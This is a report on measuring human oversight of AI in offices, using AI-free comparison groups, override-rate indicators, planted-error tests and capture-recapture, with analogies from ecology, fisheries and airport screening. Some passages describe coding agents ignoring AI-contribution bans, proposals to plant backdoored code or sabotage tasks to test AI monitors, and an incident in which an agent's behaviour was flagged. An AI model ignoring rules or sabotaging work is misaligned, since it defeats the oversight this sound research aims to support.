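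Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Without the comparison group, METR would have had only the developers' mistaken impression that AI saved time. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew large, mature projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from it.

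In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% increase. In February 2026, METR announced that the data gave an unreliable signal and that it would redesign the study.

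The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

A randomized trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on five tasks and 70% on five others, all equally long, for an average of 40%. If he withholds four of the tasks with a 70% saving, the trial includes only one of those and the five with a 10% saving. The average saving across these six tasks is 20%, half the true figure, even if they are properly assigned at random to be done with or without AI.

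METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on how much time AI saved these developers.

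Statistics can't fully correct for this, because nobody measured the missing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) calculated an overall time saving of 6% from the published data. The saving rose to 20% after a rough adjustment that assumed half the tasks and developers were missing and deliberately leaned towards large savings. TFD doesn't offer the 20% figure as a best guess.

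METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### The comparison group disappears as dependence grows

Ecologists have a similar problem with reference sites. *A Multimetric Benthic Macroinvertebrate Index for the Assessment of Stream Biotic Integrity* found few pristine streams in South Korea and no historical records of healthy ones. The national monitoring programme had concentrated on damaged streams, so the study had to add samples from two national parks.

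The sites that remain may also be unusual. *Striving for consistency in the National Wetland Condition Assessment* reports that a US survey used 277 of the least disturbed wetlands as reference sites. Of these, 170 showed none of the signs of disturbance that surveyors looked for, but the vast majority of those were in estuaries, so they provide little evidence of what an inland marsh would be like without people. METR's remaining tasks were similarly unrepresentative, because developers were most likely to withhold the ones where they expected AI to help most.

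The comparison may also become more expensive as workers come to depend on AI and the extra effort of working without it grows (METR, 2026). In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied widely, and employers rather than workers capture most of the tools' value. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents will lose access to AI.

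An employer can make AI-free work part of the job, whereas METR relied on volunteers. It can also train people to do the work by hand again, while ecologists would find it very hard to recreate a pristine river. But both become harder once staffing and deadlines depend on AI. If caseworkers handle 30 claims a day with AI and only 8 without it, managers will be tempted to cancel every AI-free drill.

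The office should set up the comparison before it introduces AI. It needs at least a few months of results from everyone, a random draw that staff can't influence, and an agreement about who may suspend the AI-free work and for how long. It should also record every refusal and unfinished task. A growing number of refusals weakens the comparison, but it doesn't prove that people have lost control, since they may simply like the software.

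### When AI gets into the comparison group

People in an AI-free group may use AI anyway. Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings, and their rules still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Suppose AI really saves 20 minutes on a claim, but caseworkers secretly use it on a quarter of the claims they are meant to do without it. The comparison will then show a saving of only 15 minutes.

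Written bans may not help much, especially when software agents do the work. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects, some of which banned AI contributions. No agent declined to contribute because of a ban, and across all the rules tested, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when the researchers quoted the ban to them, three agents never refused, and the fourth refused only 10% of the time. An office should block access to AI on AI-free tasks, as the Polish centres did by switching the system off automatically.

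AI that arrives through colleagues is harder to keep out. A caseworker in the AI-free team may copy a paragraph from an AI-drafted decision, follow a manual that AI has rewritten, or ask a friend in another team who then asks the chatbot. The office can give the team a separate folder of guidance written before it adopted AI and ask members to note any outside material they use. If results differ between claims handled with and without outside material, contamination is one possible reason.

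Using AI can also change how well people work without it. If caseworkers use AI on 95% of claims and get out of practice, they will do worse on the 5% done without it, and AI will look more helpful than it would have compared with their earlier work. To avoid this, the office would need to compare against the caseworkers' results from before AI, or against a separate team that doesn't use AI at all.

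## Choosing routine indicators and reading them correctly

AI-free teams and manual drills are expensive, so most offices will not run them often. The rest of the time, managers have to rely on indicators, which are easily recorded quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to observe. A benefits office can't observe how well its caseworkers would spot a wrong decision, but its software already counts how many AI drafts they reject.

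Researchers can't yet tell the office what a healthy value for each indicator is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The office therefore has to work out for itself what could make each indicator rise or fall.

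### Five indicators from an office's own data

In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. The table adds indicators for who proposes the options and who could still do the work.

| Indicator | What it shows | How it misleads | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject or change AI outputs | It falls if the AI improves, and also if reviewers stop looking | Results of rechecking some approved drafts |
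| Time per review | Whether people have time to check | A few long reviews hide many very short ones | Share of reviews too short for reading the file |
| Scope of decisions left to AI | How much happens without a person's agreement | A count treats trivial and serious decisions alike | Number of people affected, and money at stake |
| Share of options first proposed by people | Who sets the agenda | Staff may add options that nobody will choose | Share of the chosen options that came from people |
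| Staff able to do the task unaided | Whether people could take the work back | The same few people may be on every list | Date each person last did the task without AI |

Average review times can look fine even when most reviews are rushed. Suppose a caseworker approves nine drafts in 20 seconds each and spends 27 minutes on a tenth. Her average is three minutes, but she can't have read the first nine files. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reports repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. But reviews can also get shorter without getting worse. Software that displays the relevant page of a medical report next to the draft could save several minutes.

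The measured scope of AI decisions depends on what the office counts. If the AI system settles 10 of the office's 40 types of decision, its share of types is 25%, but those 10 types could make up 80% of all decisions. They could also be minor ones, such as rescheduling appointments.

A change in scope can distort the override rate too. Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 drafts a month and reject 8 of the 800 simple ones and 52 of the 200 difficult ones, an override rate of 6%. The office then lets the AI system settle simple claims without review. Caseworkers treat the difficult claims exactly as before, but the override rate rises to 26% (52 of 200) because they now review only the difficult fifth of the decisions. A manager might mistake this for greater vigilance. Dividing the overrides by all 1,000 decisions would give 5.2%, a slight fall from 6%.

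To find out who proposes the options, the office has to record people's ideas before they see the AI's. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A panel that awards hardship grants could list its candidates before it opens the AI system's shortlist. It should also record whether members or the AI proposed each successful candidate, since members might propose 40% of the candidates and still fund only those the AI suggested. Neither record means much if members get their lists from a chatbot.

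A list of staff who can work unaided may overstate how much work the office could take back. If ten tasks have two qualified people each, those may be twenty different people or the same two for every task. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* gives an invented example in which a bank introduces AI to sort money-laundering alerts and cuts its experienced investigators. Eighteen months later, the AI flags a complicated case with low confidence, and the mostly junior team closes it without escalating it. A headcount would not have shown that the team lacked the experience for such a case.

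### How catches stay high while fish disappear

Fisheries scientists have a similar indicator, catch per unit of effort, which might be the number of fish an angler catches in a day. A simple model relates it to the number of fish:

catch per unit of effort = *q* × *N*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of fish and *q* reflects how easily fishers catch them. The exponent *b* describes how closely the catch rate follows the number of fish. If *b* is 1, half as many fish means half the catch rate. If *b* is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the number of fish, which scientists call hyperstability. With *b* = 0.5, a 75% fall in the number of fish produces a 50% fall in the catch rate, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

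| Fish remaining | Catch rate if *b* = 1 | Catch rate if *b* = 0.5 | Catch rate if *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 63% |

Suppose a fishery agency plans to act when the catch rate has halved. It will act with a quarter of the fish left if *b* is 0.5, but with only about 3% left if *b* is 0.2.

*The illusion of plenty* (Erisman, Allen and colleagues, 2011) documented hyperstability in two fish that anglers catch off southern California, barred sand bass and kelp bass. Both species gather in large groups to spawn, and anglers kept fishing those groups. The biomass of each species had fallen by 90% since 1980, according to Aguilera in *‘Illusion of Plenty’ Masking Collapse of Two Key Southern California Fisheries*. Catch rates still remained stable for several years during the decline.

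The researchers found the collapse in data that didn't come from anglers. Power stations had to log fish trapped in their cooling systems, and divers from Occidental College had counted fish since 1974. Both species began to decline in the early 1980s, when regional water temperatures shifted, so fishing was not the only cause.

Cod in the north-west Atlantic also became more concentrated as their numbers fell. *Local overfishing may be avoided by examining parameters of a spatio-temporal model* estimated where the fish were before and after the stock collapsed. Total numbers were very high in 1986 and far lower by 1992, but the densest concentrations were in roughly the same place and about equally dense in both years, so a crew that fished only there might have noticed little change.

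### The same illusion in an office

Reviewers could create a similar illusion if they kept catching the easy errors. Suppose every 1,000 AI drafts contain 50 obvious errors, such as a missing page, and 50 subtle ones, such as a misread medical report. In the first year, the caseworkers reviewing them catch 45 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. Three years later they still catch 45 obvious errors, but only 5 subtle ones. Total catches have fallen by a third, from 75 to 50, while catches of subtle errors have fallen by five-sixths.

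Incident reports can mislead even more, because somebody has to notice a mistake before reporting it. If reviewers become less able to notice mistakes, the number of reports falls and the office appears to have improved. Managers would therefore see few incidents and smooth approvals both in a well-run office and in one where reviewers had stopped noticing errors.

In another of Deloitte's invented cases, the override rate of a bank's lending team falls sharply over eighteen months while the AI model's accuracy figures stay steady, and no alert goes off. A later review finds that analysts had gradually stopped using their own judgement on unusual applications, including a group in which reviewers had previously caught recurring bias.

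Erisman and colleagues recommend giving catch rates little weight when independent data are available. The office's independent data could include appeals that overturn its decisions, or rechecks of closed cases by staff from another office. Complaints are less independent than they seem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that claimants may not know how to object or may fear the consequences, and therefore recommends also looking at how long objections take, how often they succeed and whether the same problems recur.

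### Why the override rate has several explanations

The override rate depends on the AI system as well as on the people who review its work:

*O* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

*O* is the override rate, *e* is the share of AI drafts that are wrong, *d* is the detection probability (the chance that a reviewer catches the error in a wrong draft), and *f* is the chance that a reviewer mistakenly overrides a correct draft. The first part of the formula covers justified overrides and the second covers mistaken ones.

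Suppose reviewers never override correct drafts, so *f* is zero, and the override rate falls from 6% to 3%. The AI system may be making half as many errors, or it may be making as many as before while reviewers catch half as many. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 drafts, and a case where the override rate doesn't change.

| Situation | Wrong drafts | Detection probability | Correct drafts overridden | Override rate | Wrong drafts approved |
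|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 0 | 6% | 40 |
| Better AI | 50 | 60% | 0 | 3% | 20 |
| Worse reviewers | 100 | 30% | 0 | 3% | 70 |
| Better AI, and reviewers who miss more errors and reject good drafts | 50 | 30% | 45 | 6% | 35 |

With the better AI, half as many wrong decisions reach claimants as at the start, while with the worse reviewers, 75% more do. A manager who saw only the 3% figure couldn't tell which had happened. Approval rates for coding assistants such as Claude Code are ambiguous in the same way.

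*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the errors of a very good system are harder to spot, so the two explanations can also occur together. Halving the AI system's errors might therefore lower the detection probability as well. In the example, fewer wrong decisions would reach claimants than at the start as long as detection, initially 60%, stayed above 20%. At 20%, the number would be the same as at the start (50 × 0.8 = 40).

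Reviewers may also miss an error because the AI's answer influences them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomized study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

A low detection probability doesn't always mean that reviewers have lost skill. Gaube and colleagues describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override it. Suppose caseworkers notice 75% of wrong drafts and reject 80% of those they notice, which gives a detection probability of 60%. The office then introduces a long form for every rejection, and caseworkers reject only 40% of the wrong drafts they notice. The detection probability falls to 30%, although caseworkers still notice 75% of wrong drafts. More training would do little to help, so the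 office should shorten the form instead.

The override log gives the office only *O*, so it can't separate *e*, *d* and *f*. The office also needs to recheck samples of both approved and rejected drafts, or test reviewers with planted errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. It also suggests asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, so that agreeing no longer takes less paperwork.

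### What the Living Planet Index shows about combined scores

An office with five indicators for each of its tasks may want to combine them into one oversight score. The Living Planet Index similarly combines trends in thousands of animal populations, and ecologists still disagree about how to calculate it.

The Zoological Society of London manages the index with the conservation organization WWF, whose *Living Planet Report 2026* gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that people often misread this figure to mean that 73% of animals have disappeared or that 73% of populations are shrinking. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable.

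The index averages rates of change instead of adding up animals. For each population, researchers calculate the yearly growth rate:

*λ* = log₁₀(population next year ÷ population this year)

They average these rates within each species, and then across species, groups of animals, regions and ecosystems. To get the new index, they multiply the previous year's index by 10 to the power of the final average. This gives a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. But if one population falls by 90% and another grows by 50%, the index falls from 1 to 0.39 (the square root of 0.1 × 1.5), a 61% decline even though half the populations grew.

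The result depends heavily on the weights. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) gave more weight to groups and regions with more species, to make up for uneven data. The index fell 58% between 1970 and 2012 with these weights, but only 20% without them.

Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, argue that the method overestimates declines. They raise several problems:

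- A population of zero has no logarithm. If a series contains a zero, the method adds 1% of the population's average size to every value, so a count of zero can look like a fall of about 99%. When the critics removed the zeros, the global decline shrank from about 67% to 48%.
- Counting errors don't cancel out in short series. Suppose a stable population has three animals, and one pair of surveys counts 3 and then 5, while another counts 3 and then 1. The errors are equal and opposite, but the index falls to about 0.75.
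- A few early records can affect every later year. Four records of a single viper population from the 1970s turned the index for land animals in a region that includes Europe from a 72% increase into a 17% decrease.

The index's managers replied in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (McRae, Marconi and colleagues, 2025). They say that the index has excluded the viper population since 2020, and that the critics turned off a setting that limits yearly changes to a factor of ten. They also object that the critics' method would discard 35% of the land populations overall but 79% of those in the American tropics, where data are scarce and declines often steep. They add that nobody has enough data to calculate the true trend, so nobody can show whether the index is too high or too low.

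The critics concede this last point in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion* (2025), by Storch, Smyčka and Tószögyová. But they note that the choices about weights, sparse data and zeros all make the decline steeper. They would prefer to study how the trends of individual populations are distributed and to treat extinctions separately.

A later simulation by Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, who include several of the index's managers, supports part of their criticism. *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index* simulated stable populations. Removing values wherever the real database had gaps barely affected the result, but inserting zeros where the real database had them was enough to make the stable populations appear to decline. Some zeros represent local extinctions, however, so deleting them all could hide the most serious losses.

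### Lessons for an oversight score

An office that combines its indicators into a single score should publish the components and weights, so that others can recalculate the score with different weights. It should also list separately any task that nobody can do without AI, because good results elsewhere could hide that task's zero in an ordinary average, while a geometric mean would fall to zero regardless of the other results.

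The set of tasks an indicator covers can matter as much as its formula. The reported decline in the Living Planet Index was 69% in the 2022 edition and 73% in the 2024 and 2026 editions. According to Ritchie, almost none of the additional decline happened in the last few years. The whole trend line moved because the set of populations changed. For example, the 2022 edition included non-native species but later ones did not, and the 2026 edition added many African populations.

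Suppose the benefits office scores its oversight of each task out of 100, and this year adds two tasks that are easy to check.

| Task | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Disability claims | 90 | 80 |
| Housing supplement | 60 | 50 |
| Hardship grants | 60 | 50 |
| Renewals | Not included | 95 |
| Address changes | Not included | 95 |
| Average | 70 | 74 |

The average rose by 4 points even though the score on each of the three original tasks fell by 10. The office should therefore also report the score for the original tasks, which fell from 70 to 60, and state which tasks it added or removed.

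Leaving out tasks with short records would also skew the results. The Living Planet Index's *About the Index* explains that nearly all its amphibian data come from shorter series, so a strict minimum length would exclude a disproportionate share of them. Similarly, an office that required two years of data would leave out the tasks it had most recently handed to AI. For a single office, a page listing the indicators separately is probably more useful than any combined score.

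### When people start working to the number

An indicator can also stop working once managers turn it into a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the AI system gets 10% of drafts wrong and caseworkers catch 30% of those errors, so the override rate is 3%. Managers want more scrutiny and set a target of 5%. The easiest way for caseworkers to reach it is to reject the 30 wrong drafts in every 1,000 that they would have caught anyway and change a few words in 20 correct ones. They meet the target, but 70 wrong decisions still reach claimants.

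The target would also penalize accurate reviewers when the AI system is also accurate. If the system gets 4% of drafts wrong, a caseworker who catches every error and never rejects a correct draft has an override rate of 4%. She can reach the 5% target only by rejecting correct drafts.

People can game the other indicators just as easily. A caseworker can leave a file open without reading it, and a grants panel can add an option it does not intend to choose. Managers can make AI appear to decide less by having someone click "confirm" on each decision, or they can count everyone who attended a one-day course as able to work unaided.

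Deloitte advises banks to treat persistently low challenge rates as a warning about governance, not a sign of efficiency. That is sensible if a low rate leads someone to look at the cases, but requiring a minimum rate would encourage token overrides. Deloitte also warns that sparse or formulaic notes, together with a steadily falling override rate, may mean automation bias has become institutionalized. Requiring longer notes might not help, since caseworkers could ask a chatbot to write them.

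*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* cautions that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases. The office could have someone outside the team read a random sample of overrides each month and count how many corrected a real mistake. It should also keep individual override rates out of pay and promotion decisions, so caseworkers have less reason to inflate them.

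## Testing whether human reviewers still catch errors

An override log lists the errors that reviewers caught, but not the ones they missed. To estimate how many they miss, an office needs their detection probability, the *d* in the override formula. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey animals. A surveyor who hears no toads at a pond can't tell whether there are none or she missed them.

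### Telling an absent animal from a missed one

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, showed that repeated visits can distinguish a species' absence from a failure to detect it. If toads live at a pond all season but a volunteer hears them on only some visits, she must have missed them on the others.

Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice. They hear toads at 30 ponds on the first visit. On the second, they hear them at 18 of those 30 and at 12 others. The probability of detecting toads at an occupied pond on one visit is therefore about 60% (18 ÷ 30), and the probability of missing them on both visits is about 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The volunteers hear toads at 42 ponds altogether, which is about 84% of the occupied ponds, so about 50 ponds have toads (42 ÷ 0.84).

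With more visits, the method calculates how likely each pond's record is. Let *ψ* be the share of ponds with toads and *p* the detection probability. For three visits, two of the possible records have these probabilities:

- heard, silent, heard: *ψ* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *p*
- silent every time: *ψ* × (1 − *p*)³ + (1 − *ψ*)

The second expression has two parts because a silent pond may have toads that the volunteers missed, or no toads. A computer then finds the values of *ψ* and *p* that make the records most likely.

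MacKenzie and colleagues tried this on wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers listened for three minutes after sunset. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), but the model estimated that toads lived at about 49% of the sites. Volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 83% of sites, and the model's estimate was barely higher, at 85%. In simulations, five visits usually gave reasonable estimates if the detection probability was at least 30%, but two visits were often too few.

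An office could similarly have several caseworkers review the same drafts. However, the model assumes that nobody reports hearing a toad that isn't there, and caseworkers sometimes reject correct drafts. The office can also deliberately add errors to the drafts, which is rarely possible with toads in a survey.

### How to plant errors

Planted errors should be realistic but harmless. The best source is the office's own past mistakes, such as those claimants exposed on appeal. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer by planting wrong figures in financial briefs, including figures from an earlier period or another company and numbers with two digits swapped. A benefits office could test its caseworkers in the same way, using last year's benefit rate, another claimant's income or a swapped pair of digits.

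Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information. People may also find omissions hard to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

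The errors should vary in difficulty, but the mix has to stay the same from one test to the next. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. They will catch 55% of a set that is half easy and half hard, but only about 43% if three-quarters are hard. A manager who didn't know that the mix had changed would think the caseworkers had got worse.

Software should choose at random which drafts to alter and when. It shouldn't alter too many, because people are worse at finding rare things. If the AI system gets 1% of drafts wrong and the office plants errors in another 10%, the test may make caseworkers more alert. The office should also record how often caseworkers reject drafts it knows are correct, because someone who rejected every draft would catch every planted error.

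Removing the planted errors afterwards matters most to claimants. If the office plants errors in 120 of its 4,000 monthly claims (3%) and caseworkers catch 60% of them, they will approve the other 48. The software therefore has to hold every altered decision until someone outside the team has restored the original draft and a caseworker has reviewed it properly.

Finally, the office should report the catch rate with its uncertainty. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small audit of computer code that detected 10 of 12 planted defects. That is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval is 55% to 95%.

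### How many planted errors a test needs

The number of planted errors depends mainly on how small a change the office wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates in two periods and *p̄* is their average, the number needed in each period is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

When nothing has changed, the figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real change of this size four times out of five.

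| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42 |
| 40% | 97 |
| 50% | 388 |
| 55% | 1,534 |

With 120 planted errors a month, the office could detect a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 40% by comparing one month with another. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, it would need to compare two periods of about 13 months each. A slow decline could therefore continue for a long time before the office could detect it this way.

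The formula also treats each planted error as a separate piece of evidence. If one caseworker reviews half of them, the result depends heavily on that person, and the office needs more errors and more reviewers. If 97 errors are split among 20 caseworkers, each gets about five, far too few to judge anyone individually.

### What airports have learned

Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principles of this idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new American airport baggage scanners would randomly display fictional weapons and record whether security staff spotted them, a technique called threat image projection.

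*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added a fictional item to 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately revealed whether the item was fictional. If so, the screener had to inspect the bag again without it.

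The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more fictional items also did better in the covert tests, so the scores were useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. An office should likewise use planted errors mainly to compare periods or teams, and should not assume that caseworkers catch the same share of real errors.

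It took many images to tell good screeners from weak ones. In the first six months, a screener needed to see about 93 images before 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences in performance rather than chance. By the last six months, the number was 189, because average scores had risen and the screeners had become harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

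Employers may act on less evidence than this. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that American airports had to check these scores monthly and retrain any screener who fell below a target. At the European airport, the average screener saw 345 images in six months, or about 58 a month. If American screeners see a similar number, one month's score is weak evidence for deciding who needs retraining.

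### Tests on people who oversee AI

The evidence on people who oversee AI is much newer and more limited. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved the defect in just 28 of these 71 tasks (39%).

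In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an office can't replace the test by asking caseworkers how sure they are. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although part of that time presumably went on fixing it.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of defects participants resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have had more practice. Either way, taking part in the test seems to have improved their performance. If an office gives caseworkers feedback after one test but not after another, it can't fairly compare the two results.

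Participants' alertness may also have faded quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These figures come from only 12 and 6 people, respectively, so the difference needs a larger test. The result is still a reason not to plant errors in batches, since finding the first one may put a caseworker on guard for the rest.

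*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from the safety organization Apollo Research, proposes such tests for companies that build AI. The companies would plant flaws, such as code with a backdoor, among the work of their AI agents and report the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The paper notes that outsiders have tested the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Other fields already use similar tests. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose correct results only the regulator knows.

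### Estimating missed errors with two reviewers

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch invented errors. To estimate how many real errors they miss, an office can give the same files to two reviewers who work independently. It can then apply capture-recapture, the same calculation used to estimate how many corrections were missing from an old error log.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's errors, so her 24 finds imply a total of 60:

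estimated errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the two reviewers found 42 different errors (30 + 24 − 12), so they both missed about 18 of the estimated 60. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85. A third person should confirm each find, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises would make the estimate too high.

The method fails if the reviewers tend to find the same errors. Suppose both reviewers use the same AI tool to highlight suspicious passages, and 20 of the errors they find are now the same. The table assumes that the files really contain 60 errors in both cases.

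| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who rely on the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 30 | 30 |
| Found by the second | 24 | 24 |
| Found by both | 12 | 20 |
| Found by at least one | 42 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 36 |
| Estimated number missed | 18 | 2 |
| Actual number missed | 18 | 26 |

The second pair of reviewers missed more errors, but the estimate makes their work look almost perfect because the formula counts their agreement as evidence that few errors remain. They agree because the AI directed them to the same places.

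The errors two reviewers find can overlap too much even without AI, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose 30 errors are obvious and 30 are subtle, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 27 errors, and both find about 19 or 20 of the same ones, so the estimate is about 37 errors instead of 60.

An office can test for this problem by planting a known number of errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors and the other catches 40. If they work independently, about 20 errors should be caught by both. If both catch the same 33, the office shouldn't trust capture-recapture estimates based on their results. It could then repeat the test without the AI tool to see whether the overlap shrinks.

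Using different AI tools may partly help. In Litvak's test, the systems' detections were only partly correlated, so together they caught 22 more errors than the best system alone. But no system caught the seven omissions, so capture-recapture would not have counted them.

### How the method fared in software inspection

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture since 1992, the date given for its introduction in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several people inspect the same document or code, and the overlap between the errors they find helps a manager decide whether to inspect it again.

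Capture-recapture has had mixed results in software inspection. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates how many faults remain. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that with fewer than four inspectors, the underestimation was substantial and no version of the method was accurate enough. The example with two caseworkers is therefore useful for explaining the method, but two reviewers would be too few for an important decision.

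There are partial remedies. Most of the evaluations in the ten-year review recommended a version of capture-recapture that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, got significantly better estimates by correcting them with data from earlier inspections. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. But the ten-year review found that engineers had little practical experience with the method, and none of this work tested reviewers who share an AI assistant.

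### Why a good score can mislead

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder. GAO reported in 2019 that some covert testers had repeatedly visited the same American airports, where screeners might recognize them. It also warned that a test coordinator at the checkpoint may have alerted screeners in advance. In an office, a strange reference number or a recently edited file could also reveal a planted error. Managers should tell caseworkers that tests take place and how they will use the results, but not which files contain planted errors.

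Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. An AI system's real errors also change over time. If a new version stops making obvious mistakes and makes only subtle ones, caseworkers could still catch 60% of the planted errors in a test from 2024 while missing nearly all the real ones.

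The office could therefore plant two sets of errors. One would contain new examples of the same types and difficulty each year, to show whether caseworkers have become better or worse at catching them. The other would contain errors the current AI system has recently made, to show whether caseworkers can catch the kinds of errors it makes now.

Some failures, such as a software update that wrongly stops payments to thousands of people, are too rare or harmful to plant in live work. An office can simulate such a failure with copies of closed cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar test in which AI companies would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in an isolated copy of their software and record how often their oversight caught it. The paper acknowledges that the isolation makes the test less realistic. It also suggests tracking defects in real work, including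 those found only after release, but later checks won't find every defect either.

A perfect result in a few simulations is weak evidence. Caseworkers who caught all 20 simulated failures could still be missing about one in seven.

### When reviewers notice but can't act

A reviewer may catch an error but still be unable to prevent the harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers need expertise, time and evidence, as well as the authority to act and organizational protection when they do.

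*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an incident at OpenAI in which detection worked well but the response was slow. The company's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that. This incident would have passed a test that recorded only whether someone noticed the problem.

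Organizations can also fail to act on problems found in their tests. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the chair cited GAO's finding that covert airport tests had identified nine security vulnerabilities since 2015. As of September 2018, officials had formally resolved none of them.

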